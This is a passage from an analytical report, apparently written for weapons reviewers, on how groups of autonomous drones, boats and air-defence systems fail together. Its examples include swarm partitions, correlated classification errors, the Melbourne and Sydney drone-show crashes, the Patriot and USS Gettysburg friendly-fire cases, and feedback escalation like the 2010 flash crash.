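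The calculation also assumes that links fail independently, and they often don't. Interference or a ridge can block many links at once. Suppose interference cuts every link among the eight drones 1% of the time and leaves them perfect otherwise. Each link still works 99% of the time, and 99% of rounds are now complete, but in the other 1% no drone receives anything. If an hour's interference comes in one stretch, the drones are out of contact for 36 seconds, and each flies 720 metres at 20 metres a second.

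Sending every message three times in quick succession would make up for most scattered losses, but not for a 36-second gap in delivery. A vendor who quotes an average delivery rate should also report the longest gap.

Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expect most mobile platforms to have connection problems. Their NATO workshop report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, is mainly about software that defends computer networks, but it also covers software that needs links for "swarm intelligence", which they say a lost connection would severely impair. They question whether autonomous agents are worth the trouble where links are unreliable if the agents need stable links to decide quickly.

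### Groups that never settle

A group can also keep reassigning tasks without finishing them, much as a single drone can chatter between two behaviours. Suppose two drones follow two trucks, and the scheme always assigns each truck to the nearest drone. Each time one truck overtakes the other, the drones swap trucks. If this happens every ten seconds and a drone needs four seconds to find its new truck, each truck is out of view 40% of the time.

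A high number of reassignments for each completed task is a sign that drones are swapping tasks too often. A switching margin for the group can fix this by allowing swaps only when the gain clearly exceeds the loss from swapping. As with a single drone, the margin also delays useful changes. It should not apply when a drone crashes, because another drone has to take over its task immediately.

Drones with equal claims can get stuck in a loop. Two drones claim a barn, each receives the other's claim and gives way, and then both claim the barn again because it is free. A fixed tie-break, such as letting the lower tail number win, solves this with almost no overhead, although it will sometimes give the barn to the drone with less battery.

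In a deadlock, nothing changes because each drone is waiting for another. Suppose drone 1 may leave the truck only when drone 2 has the truck in view, but drone 2 may approach only after drone 1 has left, because a separation rule keeps them apart. Each rule is sensible on its own, but together they keep drone 1 circling until its battery runs low. An observer might see nothing wrong, but anyone reading the logs would see that each drone was waiting for the other.

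A time limit can end the deadlock if the designer also decides who moves first. For example, drone 1 could back away after 30 seconds even without a confirmation. But the truck may then go unwatched for a while, even when drone 2 was only slow and would have arrived a few seconds later.

### When the group splits

A partition is a split of the group into parts that can't exchange messages. Suppose a ridge blocks radio contact between four of the nine drones over the valley and the other five. Neither part can tell from the radio whether the missing drones have crashed or are out of contact. If each part assumes the missing drones have crashed, it takes over their work, and both parts search the whole valley.

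Duplicated work is the milder result of a split in the group. Suppose the operator has ordered that only one drone at a time may descend for a close look at a vehicle. After the split, each part sends one, so two go down. A more serious result is that an order to recall the group may reach only one part, while the other carries on. The split shows in the drones' membership lists, with five names on some and four on others, while all nine drones are still flying.

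A common remedy is a majority rule. Only a part with at least five of the original nine drones may take a joint action, and the others go to their fail-safe default. Two parts can't both have five, so they can't both act. But the rule sometimes stops the group unnecessarily. If the group splits into three parts of three, no part may act. If five drones really have crashed, the surviving four have to stop even though no other part exists.

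The rule also has to calculate each part's share of the group from the number of drones at launch. If the software counts only the drones it can contact, every part will always appear to have 100% of the group, and the rule will have no effect.

A majority rule doesn't solve the problem of a missed recall, because the part of the group that misses it may be the larger one. To handle this, the designer can make permission expire. If each drone may continue its task for only 30 seconds after the operator last renewed permission, a part that loses contact will stop within 30 seconds. But an intact group will also stop whenever the operator's link fails for longer than that.

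A group that has split can fail again when its parts reconnect. Suppose the operator cancels a task at 10:02, but only one part receives the order, and a drone in the other part renews its claim to the task at 10:03. If the group keeps the newest entry when it merges its records, it will restore the cancelled task. A cancellation therefore needs to override any claim from a drone that hadn't received it, even if the claim is newer. Restarting the task then requires a new order from the operator.

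*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) warns that if a swarm loses its communications, its drones could behave erratically and attack one another or targets nobody had designated. The paper draws an analogy with a battle in 331 BC, in which King Darius's elephants lost their handlers and lashed out among their own troops. The analogy is little evidence of how likely drones are to do this, but the paper's advice to detect when a swarm is degrading and disengage the affected weapons makes sense without it. To apply that advice, a vendor has to set a threshold at which the weapons disarm, such as how many drones the group can lose or how many seconds it can go without communication.

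### False reports and shared mistakes

Good communications can also spread mistakes. Suppose drone 1 misidentifies a farm truck as a military truck and reports it to the group. Drones 2 and 3 pass the report on, so drone 4 receives it three times, once from each drone. If drone 4's software treats each message as a separate sighting, it records three sightings when only drone 1 detected the truck. The sign of this failure is that the group's confidence rises without any new sighting.

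To prevent this, every report can include which drone made the observation and when its sensor took the reading. Drone 4 then counts the observation once, however often it arrives. This makes messages longer, and it doesn't help if drone 1 keeps looking at the farm truck and sending new reports with the same mistake. The designer can also require a second drone to check the truck with its own sensors, which takes that drone away from its area.

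The value of a second look depends on whether the drones tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five drones each classify a truck as civilian or military, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the group goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86%

If the five drones always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the four extra drones add nothing. Engineers call it correlated error when several machines make the same mistake at once because they share software, data or viewpoint.

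Most real groups probably fall in between, and even a little correlation can make the majority wrong much more often. Suppose 2% of trucks fool all five drones, perhaps because of an unusual tarpaulin. If the drones' other errors are independent and each drone is still wrong 10% of the time overall, the majority is wrong about 2.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as with fully independent errors.

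Kott and colleagues suggest running several agents, such as "3 implementations", that decide the next action by majority vote. Voting may catch more mistakes if the implementations are different programs, because drones running copies of the same program will often make the same mistakes. Building, testing and updating more than one classifier is expensive for the vendor. Having the drones look at the truck from different sides is cheaper, but it takes flying time.

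The reviewer can measure the correlation directly by having the vendor run all five classifiers on the same 1,000 scenes, using each drone's own view where possible, and count the scenes in which at least three are wrong. The count should be about 9 if the errors are independent, and will be about 100 if the classifiers always err together.

### Why a half-broken robot can be worse than a dead one

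Spare members do not necessarily make a large group reliable. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* with ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The robots had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon was shining on it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The group needed at least five working robots to move this way.

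The researchers then made one or two robots fail. The failed robots either stopped working completely or lost the use of their motors but kept emitting the infrared signal that held the group together. They ran each case ten times and measured how long the rest of the group took to get away.

| Failure | Mean time to get away |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
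| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One partly failed robot | 879 seconds |
| Two partly failed robots | 1,279 seconds, but the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A dead robot was only an obstacle, but a partly failed one acted as an anchor because its neighbours kept turning back towards its signal. The average times are rough because runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 417 seconds for one partly failed robot. Even so, the gap between the averages of 387 and 879 seconds is probably too large to be chance.

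Bjerknes and Winfield also used a model to estimate how larger groups would cope. A larger group is wider and moves more slowly, so the time it needs to get away grows in proportion to its size, at about 88 seconds per robot, or 59 minutes for a group of 40. The model assumes a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, so between four and five of the 40 would be expected to fail in that time. It also assumes the group can cope with failures in up to 10% of its members, which is four robots, so the group's reliability is only about 0.5. If robots ran three times as long before failing, the largest group with a reliability of 0.9 would grow from 20 to 70.

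The 10% limit comes from trials with ten robots, and Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that it may not hold for larger groups. The eight-hour figure comes from a study of other robots. Aircraft also behave differently, since a drone that loses its motors usually falls out of the group. A military therefore can't use the number 40 to decide how many drones it can safely fly together. But the experiment does show that adding members can make a group less reliable, and that the kind of failure can matter more than the number of failures.

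A partly failed drone can also act as an anchor in a group that divides its work by auction. Suppose drone 3's lens fogs up while its engine and radio still work. It keeps winning area A because it is closest, flies over it without detecting anything, and reports it as searched. If drone 3 had crashed, another drone would have taken over area A.

The remedy is to check what each drone achieves as well as whether it is in contact. For example, neighbouring drones could search overlapping strips and compare what they find. A 10% overlap adds roughly 10% to the search time. Bjerknes and Winfield propose that robots should detect and respond to faulty neighbours, much as an immune system does, but warn that partial failures may be very hard to detect. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) still describes the risk of failure in the field as a significant barrier to using autonomous robots in many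 settings.

### When every drone falls back at once

A fail-safe default that works for one drone can be dangerous for nine. Suppose nine drones lose their link while they are all a kilometre from home and at the same height. If each flies straight home at 20 metres a second, they all arrive at the same point after 50 seconds. They can't coordinate a landing order without the link.

The designer therefore has to set the order before take-off. If each of the nine drones returns at its own height, 10 metres from the next, the group takes up 80 metres of airspace. If the drones land 20 seconds apart, the ninth lands 160 seconds after the first and needs enough battery to wait. The drones also have to change height without crossing one another's paths. The reviewer should check the smallest distance between any two drones from the moment the link fails until the last one lands.

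A drone show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023 showed how quickly a large coordinated group can fail. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), explains how 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour. Each drone flew through a series of timed waypoints, sometimes about 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and none had sensors to avoid collisions.

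The drones could handle wind of up to 15.6 knots. Before launch, the pilots measured 12 to 14 knots on the ground but took no readings at the altitude of the show, where the wind was more than twice the limit. The pilot in command didn't know that the ground station's screen displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, and the software had no alarm for high wind.

About 15 seconds after the first drones took off, 45 were reporting errors, and another 78 were out of position within the next 30 seconds. The group then automatically started moving towards the show area. The pilot's first order to hold position failed because no drones were selected on the screen. The second order reached every drone still connected. Less than a minute later, the ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds. Many were holding position, some were trying to return and others were landing where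 they were.

The case shows that one cause can put hundreds of drones into several modes in the same airspace. It doesn't show that fail-safe manoeuvres caused the collisions, which the ATSB attributes to drones that couldn't hold their position in the wind. The operator has since added test flights with individual drones to measure the wind, and several points in the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. A weapons reviewer could require both, but they take some time before each mission, and a test flight may reveal that a mission is coming.

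### What drone shows can tell a weapons reviewer

On 25 May 2026, drones also fell during a show at the Vivid Sydney festival. The operator, Skymagic, told LBC that 89 had landed in the water. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* reports 83 in the water and six on a boardwalk, the same total. The show used up to 1,000 drones, and nobody was hurt.

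Skymagic blamed an unexpected change in the radio environment, which made some drones' positions less accurate and triggered their fail-safe landings. According to Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the company said that no drone left the safety boundary. If so, the fail-safe defaults probably worked as designed. Skymagic's head of operations said in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* that early indications pointed away from foul play. These claims come from the operator, but the ATSB opened an investigation, which it expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

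Both shows are evidence that hundreds of identical drones in the same wind or radio conditions can fail together, including the spares. The roboticists Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that safety depends on how an aircraft responds to a failure as well as on preventing it. They want an aircraft in trouble to look for the landing site with the lowest risk. In a group, it would also have to avoid the sites its neighbours have chosen.

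A reviewer can learn almost nothing from the shows about auctions, partitions or false reports. The Melbourne drones followed a fixed plan and had no software for dividing work among themselves, so they couldn't fail in that way. They didn't classify targets, and nobody was trying to disrupt them. Their loss rates don't apply to weapons either, because a military drone may tolerate much stronger wind but has to fly in places its operators didn't choose.

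The consequences differ even more. In Melbourne, the crew kept people out of an exclusion zone around the show, and the drones weighed 725 grams each. Divers recovered 236 of the 427 drones from the harbour and left 191 behind. If the drones had carried warheads, "land where you are" would have left those warheads on the harbour floor.

### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy's 2025 trials off California are closer to military use, but much less information about them is public. In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces in part. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*,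 which summarises the same report, puts the number of idled boats at more than a dozen.

Idling is a reasonable default for one boat, but in the exercise a dozen drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration. The same bad configuration on every boat would explain why so many stopped together, but that is an inference. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely.

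Anduril answered the press coverage with a blog post that included the line "We do fail … a lot". Reuters reports that the post covered problems with Lattice and two of the company's aerial drones, and that Anduril called such failures "essential and unavoidable". A configuration error is better discovered in a trial than in a war, but the trial only helps if the company finds the cause, fixes it and repeats the launch with the same number of boats. A reviewer should ask for the results of that repeat launch.

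On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it and threw the captain into the water. The Navy said the drone had received an "inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives more detail. An operator on the dock had accidentally disabled the lock that kept the drone out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, which it couldn't do while tied to the support boat.

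The engineers' fix is relevant to groups, even though this incident involved one boat under tow and was not a failure of coordination. They added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. A mistaken command broadcast to 30 boats could unlock all of them. A button on each boat would prevent that, though someone would have to press all 30.

The July accident, in which one drone boat hit another that had stalled, looks most like a group failure. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says it was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, reported that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both the collision and the capsizing on software failures and human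 error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

That explanation is about communication between a boat and its control software, and doesn't show that the two boats were coordinating. The stalled boat may have sent no warning, the warning may not have arrived, or the moving boat may have had no rule for responding to it. Each of these failures would need a different fix, though better sensors on the moving boat might have prevented the collision in all three cases.

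The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats, and that L3Harris stood by its product. To find out which explanation is right, a reviewer would need the message logs and sensor records from both boats, with their clocks synchronised. The ATSB could reconstruct the Melbourne accident almost second by second because the pilot had recorded the ground station's screen. A weapons trial can make the same kind of recording at very little cost.

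## Look for failures between systems that were not designed together

The two drone boats that collided off California came from rival companies. A coordination scheme covers only the members of one group, but every weapon operates near systems outside its group, including those of its own side, its allies and its enemies. These systems can fail in combination even when each works as its designers intended. The best evidence comes from incidents involving friendly forces, because armies and navies investigate the loss of their own aircraft and sometimes publish what they find.

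### A gun that fired at a friendly ship's decoys

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British ships off Kuwait. One crashed into the sea. The other flew towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and draws missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles away, with its Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles at close range, set to find targets automatically. According to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit Missouri, injuring nobody.

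The chaff is meant to look like a target on radar, and the gun is meant to shoot at things that do. Missouri's crew made a sensible decision for their own ship when they launched the chaff, but it changed what the gun on the other ship detected.

Military Wiki is a user-written encyclopedia, so a reviewer who wants to rely on the details should get the Navy's records. The outline of the attack is better documented. Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, a caption to a picture in the Navy's art collection, confirms that decoys confused the missile and that the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* adds that Missouri's crew had set the ship's own four Phalanx guns to engage automatically, and none fired. If both accounts are right, five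 guns of the same type were in automatic modes near the decoys and only one fired, so a test with one gun in one position could easily have missed the problem.

The gun's effective range is usually given as about a mile, so the rounds that hit Missouri had probably flown well past anything the gun was aiming at. Rounds can therefore land well beyond the distance at which a weapon is allowed to engage.

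A veto layer could block firing toward any friendly ship, but it would need the ships' current positions and would leave a gap through which a missile could approach. A radio warning before releasing chaff would help only if it were automatic or agreed in advance, because there would be little time to arrange one. At 605 knots, the speed Military Wiki gives, the Silkworm covered three kilometres in about ten seconds.

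### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of the nine caused damage.

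The same batteries were involved in three cases of fratricide (an attack on one's own or allied forces). In two of them, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three crew members. In the third, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery because the aircraft's crew believed it was an enemy battery. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft beforehand. If so, two friendly systems each treated the other as a threat.

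Classification was part of the problem. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but it could engage ballistic missiles and defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It misclassified one of the jets it shot down as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Restricting the weapon to missiles didn't protect the aircraft, because the system's classification determined what counted as a missile.

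Aircraft carry Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio signal with a coded reply and should have caught the mistakes. The Defense Science Board found that the version in use, Mode IV, "performed very poorly", and that the same thing had happened in many training exercises. Nobody had fixed the fault after those exercises revealed it.

The links between systems were also weak. The Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships were "a long way" from routinely sharing and comparing what they detected, although people tend to assume they do this. A Patriot battery could be almost alone on the battlefield. In the Tornado case, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that the aircraft's transponder failed to identify it and that the Patriot crew lacked equipment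 that might have prevented the shootdown. The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Finally, the operators had learned to trust the software. Patriot ran largely automatically, which makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

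### Why a tiny error rate was too high

In the 30 days the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while there were nine enemy missiles. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot units had observed every flight once, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Two shootdowns would then be a rate of less than one per million.

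A vendor's accuracy figure is not enough without an estimate of how many friendly and enemy objects the weapon will meet. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99.99% of friendly flights. Over the same 41,000 flights, it would still report about four friendly aircraft as missiles. If it also detected all nine real missiles, about four of its 13 missile reports, or nearly a third, would be of friendly aircraft.

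The Defense Science Board recommended better identification of friend or foe (IFF), better data sharing, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and more operator control. More operator control works only if the operators have better information than the software does. The Board also warned that the data were often too thin to establish the exact causes, so nobody knows how much the software was to blame.

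### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

The ship's captain decided to fire, but he had poor information about the aircraft around him. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had lost Link 16, the data network that connects ships and jets, for about three hours earlier that evening. People aboard believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were marked "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook the first one for an anti-ship missile.

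Other sources of information failed at about the same time. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes by displaying old data. The sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working, so a missing reply from the jets seemed to be evidence about the jets rather than a sign of a fault on the ship.

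A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem included a software fault in how systems worked together, and that it affected ships across the fleet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short press release, blames a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group. It doesn't mention software, so a reviewer who relied on it could easily miss the fault. Reviewers should always ask for the full investigation.

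Training was also a problem. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. For almost five minutes after somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire.

| Case | Software | Operators | Links between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | The gun treated decoys as a target (Military Wiki) | The crew had set it to find targets automatically (Military Wiki) | No published detail on whether Missouri warned Jarrett |
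| Patriot, 2003 | Friendly jets were classified as missiles (Defense Science Board) | Crews had learned to trust the software (Defense Science Board) | IFF worked badly, and batteries received little data from other systems (Defense Science Board) |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | A fault affected how IFF worked with other systems (The War Zone) | The captain fired, and no cease-fire order came for almost five minutes (Air Force Times) | Link 16 failed repeatedly, and its failures and those of IFF went unreported (The War Zone) |

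IFF failed in both of the later cases, which were 21 years apart. Having a person approve each shot did not make up for that, because the captain of the Gettysburg was relying on the same faulty picture as everyone else aboard.

Testers can check for these faults realistically by flying friendly aircraft towards the weapon, with its launchers disabled, and switching off IFF, the data link and each outside radar in turn. They should record how the system classifies each aircraft and how long the operators take to notice that something is missing. The display should also show the age of the last good reply, because a blank space can mean either that an aircraft didn't reply or that the ship's equipment didn't send a query.

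### Kuwait and Texas, 2026

A reviewer can learn less from two more recent cases, though both have had a lot of attention. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East. All six crew members survived. In September, Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also counts the jets as friendly-fire losses.

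Until investigators publish a cause, the shooting down of the US F-15s is not evidence for or against any view of automated coordination, so it does not yet belong on the list of failures between networked air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said suspicion had fallen on at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot probably fired. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) points out that, if the video is genuine, the aircraft were close enough for the Kuwaiti pilot to recognise the F-15E by eye.

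The Texas case is simpler. In late February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near the Mexican border that turned out to belong to Customs and Border Protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the border agency hadn't told the Pentagon its drone would be there. These are press reports, not an investigation, but if they are right, a shared flight schedule might have prevented the shootdown. *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies promised "increased cooperation and communication".

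### When each side answers the other

Opponents' systems react to each other, and these reactions can build up. Unlike friendly forces, which can share schedules, codes and test ranges, opponents share almost nothing.

Suppose two countries patrol a border with unarmed drones, and each side's software counts the other side's drones and sends out 1.2 times as many. If one side starts with ten, the other sends 12, and the first then sends about 14. After ten such responses, the number reaches about 62 (10 × 1.2¹⁰). If each side instead sends 0.9 times what it counts, ten responses reduce the number to about a third (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Engineers call this feedback, because each side's output becomes the other's input.

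| Each side answers at | After 5 exchanges | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times | 0.59 times the starting level | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 times | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 times | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

Escalation can happen even if neither side wants it. If both sides program their software to match the other exactly, but their sensors count 20% too many drones, each will respond with 1.2 times as many drones as the other sent.

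The two multipliers don't have to be equal either. The patrols grow if their product is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. If one side answers at 1.5 times and the other at 0.6, the product is 0.9 and the patrols shrink. A cautious side can therefore make the patrols shrink even when the other side is aggressive, but only by sending fewer drones than it faces. It also has to guess how cautious to be, because the other side's multiplier is secret. If it answers at 0.7 against 1.5, the product is 1.05 and the patrols still grow.

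Automation mainly shortens the time people have to notice an escalation. If there is one exchange a day, ten exchanges take ten days, and somebody will probably ask why the patrols keep growing. At one every 30 seconds, ten exchanges take five minutes, about as long as Gettysburg's strike group went without a cease-fire order.

### Two runaway markets

Feedback between competing programs has already happened in commerce. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon booksellers were each asking more than a million dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit-fly development. He tracked the prices and worked out that, once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it. The other then set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's.

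Both rules made some commercial sense. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller didn't have the book, and planned to buy it from the cheaper one if a customer ordered it. But although the first seller's multiplier was below 1, the product of the two multipliers was about 1.268, so the prices rose by almost 27% a day. The higher price went from about $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten days. It fell only after somebody apparently noticed and the cheaper seller reset its price to about $106. Neither program had a maximum price, which would have stopped the rise.

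The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 was much faster. US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official report, published that September by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes a large investor who used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

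An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes, some at a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Others have disputed how much of the crash the selling program caused, and in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day. This weakens the report's account of what triggered the crash, but matters less for the comparison with weapons, because the programs' rapid reactions to one another are well documented regardless of what started them.

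### Why competition makes accidents likelier

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, applied this reasoning to war in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He starts by observing that complex systems have faults that testing doesn't find, especially when their parts react to each other too quickly for people to step in. Competition makes these faults harder to find. An army can test its drones against copies of themselves or a simulated enemy, but not against the enemy's real software, which the enemy keeps secret and may change overnight. The enemy will also look for ways to trick the drones, and fear of being slower gives both sides a reason to remove the people who might notice a problem.

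Scharre's other concern is how much damage a weapon can do before somebody regains control of it. A soldier who misunderstands an order makes one mistake, but an autonomous weapon with a software fault may repeat its mistake until it runs out of ammunition, and so may every other weapon with the same software. He therefore sees a person in the sequence partly as a circuit breaker.

The point about testing is hard to rebut. The US Navy could test Gettysburg's systems with its own jets at any time, and still had a fleet-wide IFF fault during combat. Opposing militaries can't test their systems together at all. However, human commanders also face enemies whose orders they can't read, and they have started fights by mistake without software being involved. The cases from 2003 and 2024 also show that people don't reliably stop a system's mistakes. Automation adds speed and increases the number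 of machines that can make the same mistake, so Scharre's argument applies most strongly to large numbers of identical weapons that react within seconds.

### A wargame with thinking machines

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem with a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Participants played governments in a future East Asian crisis involving China, the United States and American allies. Both sides had AI and autonomous systems, and the players decided how much freedom to give them.

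The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a government might move an aircraft carrier. This is worrying because people may loosen control of their machines at the most dangerous point in a crisis. The game's results also suggested that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because attacking crewed forces puts lives at stake.

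A game like this can reveal a way for events to go wrong that planners had missed, but not how likely it is. This was one exploratory exercise in a fictional setting, and the players knew no real people would die. They also had to imagine how autonomous systems would behave, so the game shows how people expect machines to escalate, not what any actual weapon's software would do. Stronger evidence would come from repeating the same crisis many times with different players, and comparing games in which the machines respond quickly with games in which they must wait for approval.

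### What limits an escalation

Critics of the comparison with markets point out that a price can double forever, but a launcher has a fixed number of missiles and a drone has a limited range and battery. In the border example, if each side owns only 40 drones, the growth stops at the eighth exchange. That may be too late, because 40 drones on each side is still four times the starting level, and if the weapons carry warheads, using up the ammunition is the disaster that everyone wanted to avoid. Limits are more useful when somebody sets them well below what the weapon can physically do, just as a maximum price would have helped the booksellers.

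Commanders can also hold their systems back. This is probably the best response to slow escalations, such as a build-up of patrols over several days. It works less well in fast ones, because a commander needs time to notice the pattern, believe it and reach the weapons by radio. RAND's players suggest that some commanders will also face pressure to do the opposite.

Trading programs interact thousands of times a minute, whereas most weapons spend most of their time not firing. Governments also usually have political reasons to avoid a war, while nothing comparable restrains trading programs from causing a crash. On the other hand, an exchange can pause every trader at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no authority can pause two armies or undo a strike. The comparison with markets therefore probably overstates how easily weapons would escalate out of control, but understates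 how hard it would be to stop them and repair the damage.

There is so far no well-documented public case of opposing autonomous weapons escalating a fight by themselves, but this is only mildly reassuring because few such weapons have faced each other. A runaway war across a whole front seems much less likely than a local clash in which a few automatic systems react to each other for a minute or two. A local clash could still lead to a larger conflict if governments mistook it for a deliberate attack.

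### Signals, rules and pauses

Opponents could agree on signals that show what a machine is doing. For example, an uncrewed boat might display a light or send a radio code that means "unarmed" or "returning home", which would help a nervous operator work out why the boat has turned. But an enemy can fake the signal, and one that reveals a boat's position may be too dangerous to use in a war. A missing signal is also ambiguous, as Gettysburg's crew discovered with IFF, so software shouldn't treat it as proof of hostility. These signals seem most useful in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid an accident and gain little by cheating.

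Rules of conduct have a better record. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned simulated attacks on each other's ships and set out signals for ships manoeuvring close together. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). An engineer could turn a rule such as "keep 500 metres away from foreign vessels" into a veto and test it without seeing the other side's software, but "act with caution" would be much harder to program. Even a precise rule can fail if the two sides' sensors measure the distance differently, so the vendor should test it with realistic position errors.

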